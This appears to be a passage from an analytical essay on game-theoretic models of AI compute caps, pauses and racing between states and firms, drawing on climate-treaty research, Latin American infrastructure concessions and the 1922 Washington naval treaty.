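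The formulas in Harstad's 2024 survey imply that up to 21 countries can join a treaty when the discount factor is 0.9 and the marginal cost of clean capacity rises as steeply as the marginal value of energy falls. If the marginal cost rises twice as steeply, the maximum is four, because investment matters less and a short treaty therefore does less harm to a country outside. But if clean capacity is very cheap to expand, a large group loses so much by underinvesting that it would rather sign a long treaty without the missing country.

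The result depends on timing. Harstad reports that Eichner and Kollenbach found that only small coalitions form in a version of the model where even short treaties cause no hold-up. Helm and Schmidt found that participation can also be low when countries invest before deciding whether to join.

### Investments that change the temptation to cheat

*Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Harstad, Lancia and Russo, 2019) drops the assumption that governments stay within their emissions limits. In each period, countries invest and then choose high or low emissions. Everyone can see these choices, but the others can respond to high emissions only in the next period, by ending cooperation for good. If the countries are patient enough, they can comply while investing the efficient amount. If they are somewhat less patient, the best agreement moves their investment away from that amount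 to make cheating less tempting.

The direction of the distortion depends on the technology:

- Clean technology, such as wind power, reduces the benefit of emitting more. Countries should invest more in it than would otherwise be efficient.
- Brown technology, such as drilling equipment, increases the benefit of emitting more. Countries should invest less in it.
- Adaptation technology, such as sturdier infrastructure, reduces the harm that emissions do to the country that owns it. Countries should invest less in this too, because the less a country suffers from its own emissions, the more it gains by emitting more.

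The earlier example of two rival states shows why overinvesting can be worthwhile. With idle chips, each gets 3 a year if both restrain themselves, 1 if both race, and 5 if it races alone. Suppose each state can spend 1 a year on a tool that makes restraint worth 0.8 more and does nothing for a state that races. Even a state that restrains itself gets back 0.2 a year less than it spends on the tool. But a state has already paid for the tool when it decides whether to race, so racing alone now yields 4, compared with 2.8 for restraint. The gain from cheating falls from 2 to 1.2.

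If a breach leads to permanent racing, the tool lowers the minimum discount factor from 0.50 to 0.40. States with a discount factor of 0.45 should therefore buy it, since without it they would race and get 1 a year instead of 2.8. If the punishment lasts only one year, which is more credible, the tool lowers the minimum from 0.67 to about 0.4.

Harstad and colleagues conclude that countries with little to fear from climate change should invest the most in clean technology or the least in brown technology, because they are the most tempted to cheat. Yet negotiators often offer these countries easier terms to persuade them to join.

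The advice to overinvest in clean technology has an exception. *Prices vs. Quantities for Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Harstad, Lancia and Russo, 2021) finds that a treaty with emission caps may have to require countries to invest less and punish those that don't. A country with a lot of clean capacity gains little from extra emissions, so it may be unwilling to raise them in response to another country's breach. In the version in Harstad's 2024 survey, this problem arises first when the marginal cost of clean capacity rises less than half as steeply as the marginal value of energy falls.

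### Chips and safety research

The result about temptation carries over to AI most easily. Harstad and colleagues let investment be anything that changes the benefits and costs of emitting, so their proof doesn't depend on a particular technology such as windmills. It does require the parties to face a prisoner's dilemma and to be able to see each other's investments. The same reasoning suggests the following classification for AI.

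| Investment | Effect on keeping the limit | Effect on breaking it | Closest climate technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips beyond what a compute cap allows | None | More profitable | Brown |
| Safeguards that help a model meet a limit on risk | Cheaper | Little change | Clean |
| Methods that protect a developer from accidents while it races | Little change | Less dangerous for the developer | Adaptation |
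| Algorithms that need less computing power | Cheaper under a compute cap | May also be more profitable | None |

In the earlier example, idle chips raised the gain from racing, so impatient rivals may need to limit how many chips they own as well as how they use them. But safety researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Harstad and colleagues find that when clean and brown technologies strongly complement each other, the best agreement does not shift entirely to clean technology. An AI agreement might likewise have to allow some chips for safety work, even though their owner could divert them to racing.

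Safety research makes an agreement easier to keep only if it helps developers more when they comply than when they cheat. Suppose a free new method prevents accidents only when a state races, and adds 1 to that state's yearly payoff. Racing alone then yields 6, mutual racing yields 2, and restraint still yields 3. If each state would respond to cheating by racing permanently, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain restraint rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Two states with a discount factor of 0.6 would restrain themselves without the method, but with it they race, and each gets 2 a year instead of 3. The method would help both states if they were going to race anyway.

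Harstad's result about expiry can reverse for chips. In the climate model, investment falls as a treaty nears its end because owning windmills weakens a state's bargaining position, whereas owning chips may strengthen it. Suppose one state spends 1 on chips that would transfer 2 from its rival to itself in a race. If the cap expires and the states negotiate a new one, the default is racing, which would now give them 3 and −1. Restraint is worth 6 in total, so they can gain 4 by agreeing. If they can pay each other and they split this gain equally, the buyer gets 5, before subtracting the cost of the chips, and its rival gets 1. Without the chips, each would have got 3, so the buyer has gained 2 by spending 1, even though it never uses the chips. Its rival has the same incentive, but if both buy, the advantages cancel out and each has wasted 1. Neither would gain by buying if the old cap remained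 in force as the default and both states were certain to obey it.

The case for an overly strict default is also weaker under a compute cap. Such a default rewards any investment that makes the limit less burdensome. Under an emissions cap, that means windmills, which reduce pollution. Under a compute cap, it includes algorithms that get more capability out of each chip, which could defeat the cap's purpose. A deployment limit based on measured risk would reward safeguards instead, so Harstad's argument fits it better. But the parties would have to agree on how to measure risk, and each developer would have to gain more from its own safety research than each rival does. Published research may well not meet this second condition, because rivals can use it too.

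An approaching expiry date may discourage safety research, but how much is unknown. Harstad's hold-up problem is serious only if the investment lasts longer than the agreement. A safety method that works on several generations of models could weaken its owner's position at the next negotiation, while one that becomes obsolete within a year would have little effect on it.

The participation result is also unproved for AI. Battaglini and Harstad rely on a country staying out for one period and then returning to the same agreement. A state that spent that period racing might gain a lead and see no reason to return. In the model of self-enforcing agreements, a cheat gains one period's advantage before the others respond. If a secret training run could decide the race within that period, the later loss of cooperation would not deter cheating.

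## How long can rivals keep a compute cap while computing power grows?

The two rival states in the earlier examples faced the same payoffs every year, but real rivals gain and lose power while an agreement is in force. A state that expects to be stronger later can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and associate it with James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell's article as the standard example of how a shift in power can turn bargaining into conflict even when both sides have complete information.

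Suppose a declining state and a rising state share benefits worth 100, of which 10 arrive this year and 90 later. A war would cost each side 10 and give the winner all remaining benefits. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning this year, but only 30% next year. Fighting now is worth 60 to it and 20 to its rival, so both would prefer a peaceful split of 65 and 35. But next year the rising state could expect 53 from fighting, so it would leave the declining state at most 37 of the remaining 90. Even if the declining state also took all 10 of this year's benefits, it would have only 47. It therefore attacks now, although both sides know they would be better off with the 65 and 35 split.

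A shift in power that is hard to see can weaken a compute cap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries whose AI systems stop advancing under an agreement while their computing power keeps growing. The gap between their best models stays the same, but each country has less and less time to respond if the other secretly breaks the agreement.

### A pause during which the chips accumulate

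Gan's model tests agreements like Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop the research that makes models more capable, but they continue safety research and keep serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months. The agreement limits how the countries use their chips, but not how many they own.

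If the follower secretly restarts its research, the leader's response window lasts until the follower catches up. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader has already discovered. Absorption closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first and none at the end, when the follower relies entirely on its own slow research. A six-month lag therefore takes 12 months to close.

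If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a, the leader's head start is G, and the follower absorbs a share δ of the gap each month, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a).

During the pause, G stays the same but a rises, because the follower has more chips for any secret programme. In the model, quadrupling computing power only doubles research speed, so research speed doubles once a year. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

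The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments. The 81% follows from them and the model's other assumptions, and nobody has measured it.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much?

Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. It expects half of the control if both countries pause or both develop AI, all of it if it develops AI alone, and none if only its rival does. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

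| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival never responds | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

For example, a mutual pause leaves a 90% chance of benefits worth 3, minus a cost of 0.2, for an expected payoff of 2.5. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 1.0.

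Let m be the rate at which inspectors would detect a secret programme, in findings per month, and let w be the response window in months. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). If the finding comes in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both race. Compliance therefore pays if

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)).

Deterrence requires mw, the monthly detection rate times the window in months, to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, which gives inspectors at least a 32% chance of catching a violator in time. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, so inspectors could take up to 31 months on average to find a secret programme and still deter one.

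Monitoring also costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the critical response window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to prevent a breach costs more than the agreement is worth.

A 32% chance of detection deters a government that weighs the payoffs according to the model, but a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would require an m of about 0.19. This would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. The version of the agreement that leaves countries better off therefore offers little protection against a government that is reckless or has misjudged its chances.

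### Why the agreement fails after 18.9 months

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Monitoring needed, in findings per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Cooperation is possible before month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches 6.89 months, but it is not assured, because racing is also an equilibrium throughout. After two years, inspectors could still deter a breach, but each country would get a payoff of 0.699 after paying them and 1.0 from racing, so both would refuse to pay.

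A government that judged the agreement by comparing the two countries' models would see no change during those 18.9 months. Yet an inspection system that finds violations within ten months is fast enough at first but too slow a year later. Gan therefore suggests tightening the detection standard over time or setting an earlier date for restarting development.

Limiting the growth of computing power would also help. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the last date falls to month 10.9. If it did not grow at all, the response window would never shrink. This is a second reason to limit how many chips rivals own, besides the temptation idle chips create. But a country that stopped buying chips would have fewer for its customers and for safety research, and the model does not include that loss.

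### What would move the date?

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research while they comply | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
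| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

With monitoring at half the cost, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the pause's 36-month length. A rival that started cheating at that point could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Matched safety research works by making the pause safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the chance of catastrophe during a full pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10% in the payoff table raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The extra research benefits only countries that comply, because a country that cheats goes back to its own programme, so it avoids the problem with safety methods that make racing alone less dangerous. The agreement would still last longer than the original even if verifying the research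 raised monitoring costs by up to 27%.

Agreement is hardest between rivals with equal computing power. A follower that matches the leader's computing power but is six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the example's prices, the agreement can't start. It could if monitoring cost half as much, because the critical window would then be about 3.45 months.

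Unequal stakes also make a pause harder to keep. A leader that expects to win 55% of the control in a race expects the same share under the pause, so the follower gains less by cooperating and more by cheating. Countries may therefore need to share the benefits of a pause more evenly than their current strength would suggest.

### How much weight can the 18.9 months bear?

Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and that the other national payoffs and the monitoring cost are illustrative too. The date changes a lot when the inputs change, so it is much less robust than the result that growing computing power shortens the response window.

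The payoff table gives a race a 40% chance of catastrophe, but the paper's own simulation puts it at 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Six months of safety research lower the risk enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Under milder assumptions that put the risk from a race at 28%, the countries gain so little from pausing that they would stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

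The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field, at month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead is worth 3.2 only if the follower can use it for something important.

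Two other simplifications matter for a commitment made before capital is sunk. The model takes the growth of computing power as given, but governments and companies choose how many chips to buy. They might buy more during a pause because a large stock would make a breakout faster or give them more leverage in the next negotiation. The model also treats each review date separately and values the pause at the full 2.5 every time. If both countries expected the agreement to collapse in month 19, pausing in month 18 would be worth less than 2.5, and the collapse could come sooner. Gan notes that repeated renewals could have the opposite effect, because countries that expect to keep dealing with each other have more to lose.

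The countries in the model can't renegotiate. A secret programme, once begun, runs to the end, so if it is found, both countries race and each get 1.0. If they could renegotiate, both would prefer to resume the pause, which would raise their combined payoff by 3. If they split that gain equally, the violator would be back at 2.5 and would have lost nothing by being caught, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. If the victim could claim three quarters of the gain, the violator would end up with 1.75, the critical window would rise to about 11.9 months, and the agreement would last less than a month. So this pause, like the cap between the two rival states, needs a penalty that the victim wants to collect.

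### Racing and pacing when both firms fear the same disaster

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without any government or treaty. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, and can change its speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. There is no danger of disaster while the more capable firm stays level with that knowledge or behind it. Once that firm moves ahead, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α when it develops AI at full speed, and falls at rate β when its rival does. The firms are "pacing" when they keep level with safety knowledge and "racing" when they go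 at full speed.

The simplest version has a constant disaster rate λ whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. If both firms pace, slowing from full speed to the speed of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) and avoids the risk λ. If λ is smaller than this loss, they can't sustain pacing. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still harms it at the full rate. If λ exceeds this larger loss, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while on its own. If λ is between the two losses, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

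Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, the discount rate is 15%, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. The two boundaries are then 5% and 10% a year.

| Disaster rate per year | Equilibria when firms can see each other's progress | Longest time firms could hide progress and still pace |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only | Pacing is impossible |
| 5.5% | Racing and pacing | About 1 year |
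| 6% | Racing and pacing | About 2 years |
| 8% | Racing and pacing | About 8 years |
| Above 10% | Pacing only | No limit |

In the middle range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a public pledge might help by changing those expectations. Below 5%, a pledge would not be enough, because either firm could do better by racing, whatever its rival did. Faster safety research widens the range in which firms can pace, since they give up less growth by staying level with that research.

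The last column shows the effect of hidden capabilities. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting each firm conceal its progress for a fixed time. A firm that races unseen builds a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out, so longer concealment makes cheating more profitable. With any concealment, racing is also an equilibrium at every level of danger, although this part of the paper uses a weaker test for equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

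The model has no sunk capital and no direct cost of developing AI, so in that respect its firms resemble companies that have already paid for their chips. A company that still had to buy chips would gain less from going faster, as in the data-centre example. Two firms might therefore be willing to pace before they build but not afterwards, even if the danger is the same.

One of the paper's results, which covers a wider class of profit functions, relies on a threat to race for ever. It shows that if the danger is not too great, the firms can pace permanently exactly when each prefers pacing to mutual racing. They pace until one of them deviates, and then both race permanently. Since both prefer pacing, this threat is as doubtful as the one between the two rival states. If the firms can talk after a breach, they will probably call off the race.

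Pacing in the main model does not depend on the threat of permanent racing. If one firm pulls ahead, the other races to catch up and has no reason to agree to stop before it does. When the danger is great enough, the leader prefers to let it catch up, since a disaster would end the leader's profits too. If firms can hide their progress, then at disaster rates between 5% and 10% they keep to pacing in the paper because they expect permanent racing once a breach is discovered. That threat is less credible, because both firms would probably rather stop racing if the violator hasn't yet gone far beyond what is safe.

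### Is a race a problem of trust or of temptation?

The models so far differ on whether a country would want to race if it were certain that its rival would not. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a country would not want to race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, as advocates of a race assume, then rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of the system would be as dangerous as losing a war, and the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own country's democracy.

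Katzke and Futerman conclude that if states understand these dangers, they face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to racing alone and races only if it expects the other to. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. For the argument to work, a country that races alone must get 2 and one that holds back alone must get 0, although the paper's table swaps these two values. A country that believes its rival will hold back with probability q should also hold back if 10q ≥ 2q + (1 − q), so it needs to be only about 11% confident. Even very imperfect verification could therefore be enough.

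*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows what this conclusion depends on. In its model, the first country to develop AI that can replace human thinking in most work receives a payoff of A, and the second receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a lower probability, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss c from accidents, misuse or war.

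Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than the shared loss c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and the countries have a trust problem. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.2, the gain is 24, so a shared loss of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a loss of 40 produces a trust problem.

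With the same figures, a country in the second case should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will too is at least 24/c. That threshold is 60% when c is 40, but only 10% when c is 240. So "far from perfect" verification is enough when the shared danger is many times larger than the advantage of going first. If the winner gains a decisive military advantage, the race is more dangerous, as Katzke and Futerman say, but coming second is also much worse. Their argument holds only if the danger grows by more than the advantage of going first.

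Gan's payoffs describe a prisoner's dilemma because racing alone carries only a 20% chance of catastrophe. If that chance were above 34%, a country would get less than 2.5 by racing alone, and the game would become a trust problem. Neither side would then be tempted to race alone, so inspectors would only need to reassure each side. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how dangerous governments believe it is to race alone, and two governments may well believe different things. Monitoring strong enough to deter a tempted rival also reassures a cautious one, so planning for the easier trust problem seems unwise.

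Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the breakthrough may come in any of many rounds. Caution is easier to sustain when an early breakthrough is unlikely and the countries earn more from caution before it arrives. One variant relies on the same doubtful threat of permanent racing.

Even a problem of trust is hard to solve if inspection is dangerous. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to weaken a country's defences. Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, so this security risk would shorten the agreement further. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, because it would need the largest data centres, and that states could keep their military systems elsewhere. They acknowledge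 that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. By late 2026, the largest data centres also served ordinary customers, so inspectors who can see a building from a satellite still need to know what its chips are doing.

### Can the leading state promise restraint in advance?

Verification can show that a rival is keeping to a cap today, but not what it will do if it later gains an overwhelming advantage. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could promise beforehand never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They are not sure AI could ever make such a threat possible. But governments that believed it could might attack to prevent it, so the United States would have a selfish reason to reassure them.

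Such a promise has to survive changes in a state's power and aims. A state that no longer needs allies or trade has little to fear from breaking its word. Its leaders may also be replaced, or may come to want things they didn't want when they were weaker. Public promises put a government's reputation at stake, but voters who gained from a broken promise to a foreign adversary might not punish their leader for it, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the state.

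Spending money to prove good intentions works even less well. Suppose a peaceful state would gain 50 by reaching its advantage without being attacked, while an aggressive state would gain 200 because it plans to dominate its rivals afterwards. If the proof costs 40, both kinds of state will pay for it, and if it costs 60, only the aggressive one will. The money is gone whatever the state does later, so spending it gives the state no reason to keep its promise.

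Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state recovers only by keeping its word. The United States, for example, could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke the commitment. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, which could be enormous. A sum that looks huge today might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. A stake that grew with the country's advantage, such as a share of its computing power, might work better than money.

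A state could also try to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. This would reassure rivals completely if they could be sure of it. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would have to check that no secret system existed and that the approved systems would not help build an unrestricted one. Even systems that followed the restriction might invent ordinary technologies that a government could turn into weapons.

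The promise does not have to be perfect if rivals are unsure that the United States will ever be able to dominate them. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that AI could make such domination possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first if so, and a 50% chance that it would then use its power to destroy other states. The overall chance of that outcome is 10%. If the rival would risk a war at anything above 8%, a set of promises that halved the last probability would lower the overall chance to 5%, and the rival would not risk a war. If the rival were certain about the first two, the same promises would lower the overall chance only to 25%. Patell and Guest expect that no single measure would be enough but that several together might be. If rivals expect to catch up eventually, the promise needs to last only until they do.

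## What happened to earlier limits on large sunk investments?

Governments and companies have renegotiated limits on expensive, long-lived assets many times. Two of the best-documented cases are Latin America's infrastructure concessions and the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936. Courts could in principle enforce the concessions but not the treaties.

### Concessions in Latin America

A concession gives a company the right to run a public service, such as a water system or a toll road, usually for 15 to 30 years. The company collects what users pay, makes the investments the contract requires, and returns the assets to the government at the end. Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, studied 942 of these contracts awarded by 17 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean between the mid-1980s and 2000. He counts a contract as renegotiated if it changed substantially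 in a way it had not provided for, which excludes scheduled price reviews. His definition does not distinguish changes both sides wanted from changes one side forced on the other.

| Sector | Concessions | Renegotiated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 273 | 3 | 1% |
| Energy | 256 | 25 | 10% |
| Transport | 276 | 151 | 55% |
| Water and sanitation | 137 | 102 | 74% |
| All | 942 | 281 | 30% |

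Sunk capital alone can't explain these differences, because telephone networks and power stations are also expensive and hard to move. Guasch points to competition. A government that could buy electricity from someone else had less to fear when a company threatened to leave, much as a backup supplier protected the public in the data-centre example. Countries also differed within a single sector, with Argentina renegotiating 34 of its 40 transport concessions and Chile 6 of its 27.

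Renegotiation came early, after 2.2 years on average overall, 1.6 years in water and 3.1 years in transport. These averages are probably too short because the data stop in 2000, so a contract awarded in 1998 counts as renegotiated only if it changed within about two years. The cut-off also makes the shares in the table too low.

Most of the changes favoured the companies. Of the renegotiated contracts, 62% ended with higher prices for users and 19% with lower ones. Companies were able to delay their required investments in 69% of cases and reduce them in 62%.

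So companies often escaped spending they had promised but not yet done. Their leverage in those cases probably came less from the money they had sunk than from the government's dependence on the service. Guasch says governments were usually unwilling to let a concession fail, because they feared the political backlash and the cost of finding another operator. He also finds that 11% of concessions were renegotiated when they went to the bidder offering the government the highest fee, compared with 60% when they went to the bidder offering users the lowest price. The difference remains when he allows for other features of the contracts. A company that has paid a large fee has more to lose by walking away, so here sunk capital seems to have helped protect the original terms from the company's demands.

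### Who asked for the changes?

According to Guasch, companies asked for 61% of the renegotiations, governments for 26%, and both together for the rest. Governments asked more often than companies in a narrower dataset of 307 water and transport concessions awarded from 1989 to 2000, used in *Renegotiation of concession contracts in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2008). *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2005) reports that 162 of these concessions changed, 94 at the request of governments, 53 at the request of companies and 15 at the request of both.

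Part of the conflict may arise because the smaller dataset leaves out concessions whose outcome or renegotiation date is unknown. The choice of sectors does not explain it, since Guasch's own figures show companies requesting renegotiation more often than governments in both water and transport. The label for who made the request is also unreliable, because a company's poor performance may have caused some of the governments' requests (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2002, *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America*, an earlier version of the 2008 article).

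The party that asks for a renegotiation does not always gain from it. Mexico's government led many renegotiations after a currency crisis bankrupted operators. Some operators got longer contracts or subsidies, and in other cases the government took over the project. In 1997 it rescued a programme of 52 private toll roads at a cost of $7–12 billion, or 1–1.7% of national income.

Governments also used their power against companies that could no longer leave cheaply, as the obsolescing bargain predicts. In 1995, a new local government in Tucumán, Argentina, tried to limit price rises that its predecessor had agreed with a water company, and the company gave up the concession the following year. In the 2005 paper, 79% of government-led renegotiations came after the first national election during the contract, while company-led ones were spread more evenly.

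Investors charge for this risk in advance by requiring a higher annual return. Guasch and colleagues cite estimates that the increase is two to six percentage points. An increase of five points would raise users' prices by about 20%, or cut what a bidder would pay for the concession by about 35%.

### What did a regulator change?

Only 17% of concessions were renegotiated where a regulatory agency existed when the government awarded the contract, compared with 61% where there was no agency. These raw rates mix sectors and countries, so they overstate the effect to expect from creating an agency alone. Guasch and colleagues still find fewer company-led renegotiations where an agency existed, after controlling for contract type, institutional quality and the state of the economy. The effect on government-led renegotiations is about half as large.

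The finding weakens when the 2002 paper corrects for the possibility that the parties chose a contract's terms because they already expected trouble. The regulator's effect then loses statistical significance in three of five versions. The paper's explanation is that regulators may work mainly by helping to write better contracts, in which case correcting for the contract's terms would remove part of their effect.

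How often contracts were renegotiated also depended on the form of the limit. Contracts that capped the price a company could charge were renegotiated in 42% of cases, compared with 13% for contracts that adjusted the price to give the company a set return. Under a price cap, the company bears the loss when costs rise or demand falls, and recessions made renegotiation more likely. A fixed compute cap would likewise leave the developer with most of the risk from unexpected changes.

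### Bidders who expect to renegotiate

If companies expect a government to agree to a higher price later, the auction may choose the wrong company. Suppose an efficient company needs $10 a unit to run a water system at a fair profit, and an inefficient one needs $12. The efficient company expects to be held to its bid, so it offers $10. The inefficient one has good political connections and expects a 75% chance of a $4 price increase later. That is worth $3 a unit on average, so it can win with an offer of $9 and still expect a fair profit. Users then pay the inefficient company $12 a unit on average, instead of paying the efficient one $10.

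Guasch finds some support for this in how governments awarded the contracts. Outside telecommunications, 46% of concessions awarded by competitive bidding changed later, compared with 8% of those that a government negotiated with a single company. He thinks companies in direct negotiations got generous terms at the start and had little left to ask for.

But 78% of the directly negotiated contracts were in energy, where renegotiation was rare. If both groups had followed the average rate for each sector, about 51% of the bid contracts and 20% of the negotiated ones would have been renegotiated, so the sector mix accounts for most of the gap. In regressions, Guasch finds that bidding raises the chance of renegotiation, while the 2002 paper finds no clear effect at first and a lower chance once it corrects for the choice of contract. The low-bid problem is plausible, and Guasch describes several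 suspicious bids, but nobody has measured how much of the renegotiation it caused.

His remedy is to hold companies to their bids and let some concessions fail, which would teach later bidders to be realistic. Governments seldom did this, and only 48 of the 2,485 private infrastructure projects worldwide between 1990 and 2001 were cancelled.

A safety commitment can have the same selection problem. If governments or customers favour the developer that promises most, a developer that expects to be released from its promise can win by promising more than one that intends to keep its promise.

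### The naval limits of 1922

In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the largest navies stop building battleships and scrap many of those they had. All the main powers wanted to spend less. The following February, five of them signed a treaty limiting the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, the British Empire and Japan, with about 1.7 each for France and Italy. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, contains the treaty's text.

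| Power | Capital ships at the start, in tons | Eventual limit on capital ships | Limit on aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 526,000 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 559,000 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | about 300,000 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | about 220,000 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | about 180,000 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The American and British figures in the first column include a few agreed exchanges of old ships for new ones. The starting fleets did not match the ratio because each navy kept particular ships it already owned. The powers planned to reach the ratio as those ships wore out. They could replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion, and they agreed not to start any new ones for ten years, apart from some named exceptions.

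The limits also applied to ships still under construction. The United States agreed to give up 13 unfinished capital ships as well as 15 old ones. One of the 13, the battleship *Washington*, was about three quarters complete when the navy sank it as a target in 1924. The treaty made it hard to keep a condemned ship in reserve, because a navy had six months to make it unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping it.

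### The dispute over *Mutsu*

Hughes's plan let each of the three largest navies keep one battleship of the newest generation. Japan was to keep *Nagato* and scrap its sister ship *Mutsu*, which the plan classed as unfinished. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval-history blog, the Japanese delegates replied that *Mutsu* had entered service a few weeks earlier. They added that donations from schoolchildren had paid for much of the ship, so scrapping it would damage public morale.

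Japan kept *Mutsu*, which it had already paid for, and agreed to scrap more of its older ships. In return, the United States completed *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, both more than 90% finished, and scrapped two older battleships. Britain had nothing comparable under construction, so it was allowed to build two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons and scrapped four old ones when the new ships were ready. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, the deal over *Mutsu* added five battleships to Hughes's opening plan.

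These decisions can be explained without the sunk-cost fallacy. If a battleship costs $40 million, one that is 90% complete needs another $4 million and one that is a quarter complete needs $30 million. Both will be equally powerful, so a government allowed to keep only one should keep the one closer to completion, whatever it has spent so far. Scrapping *Mutsu* would have saved Japan almost no construction money. The government could not recover the schoolchildren's donations, but it could still lose support by destroying what they had bought.

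Britain's sunk investment before the conference was mostly for show. It had formally ordered new capital ships a few weeks earlier, and Navy General Board reports a consensus among historians that it did so only to have something to give up. The Treasury did not intend to pay for them. Britain had the same motive as the state in the earlier example that bought chips only to strengthen its position in the next negotiation, but an order it could cancel cost much less than a purchase.

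### Carriers and cruisers

The treaty let the owners of unfinished hulls recover some of their money. Each power could convert two condemned ships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, above the normal carrier limit of 27,000. The United States converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which used up almost half of its carrier allowance, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

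Letting navies convert hulls into aircraft carriers made the Washington Naval Treaty's limit on battleships easier to accept. But the conversions also moved capital into the kind of ship that would replace the battleship as the main weapon at sea. Few people foresaw this in 1922, and the treaty classed all existing carriers as experimental.

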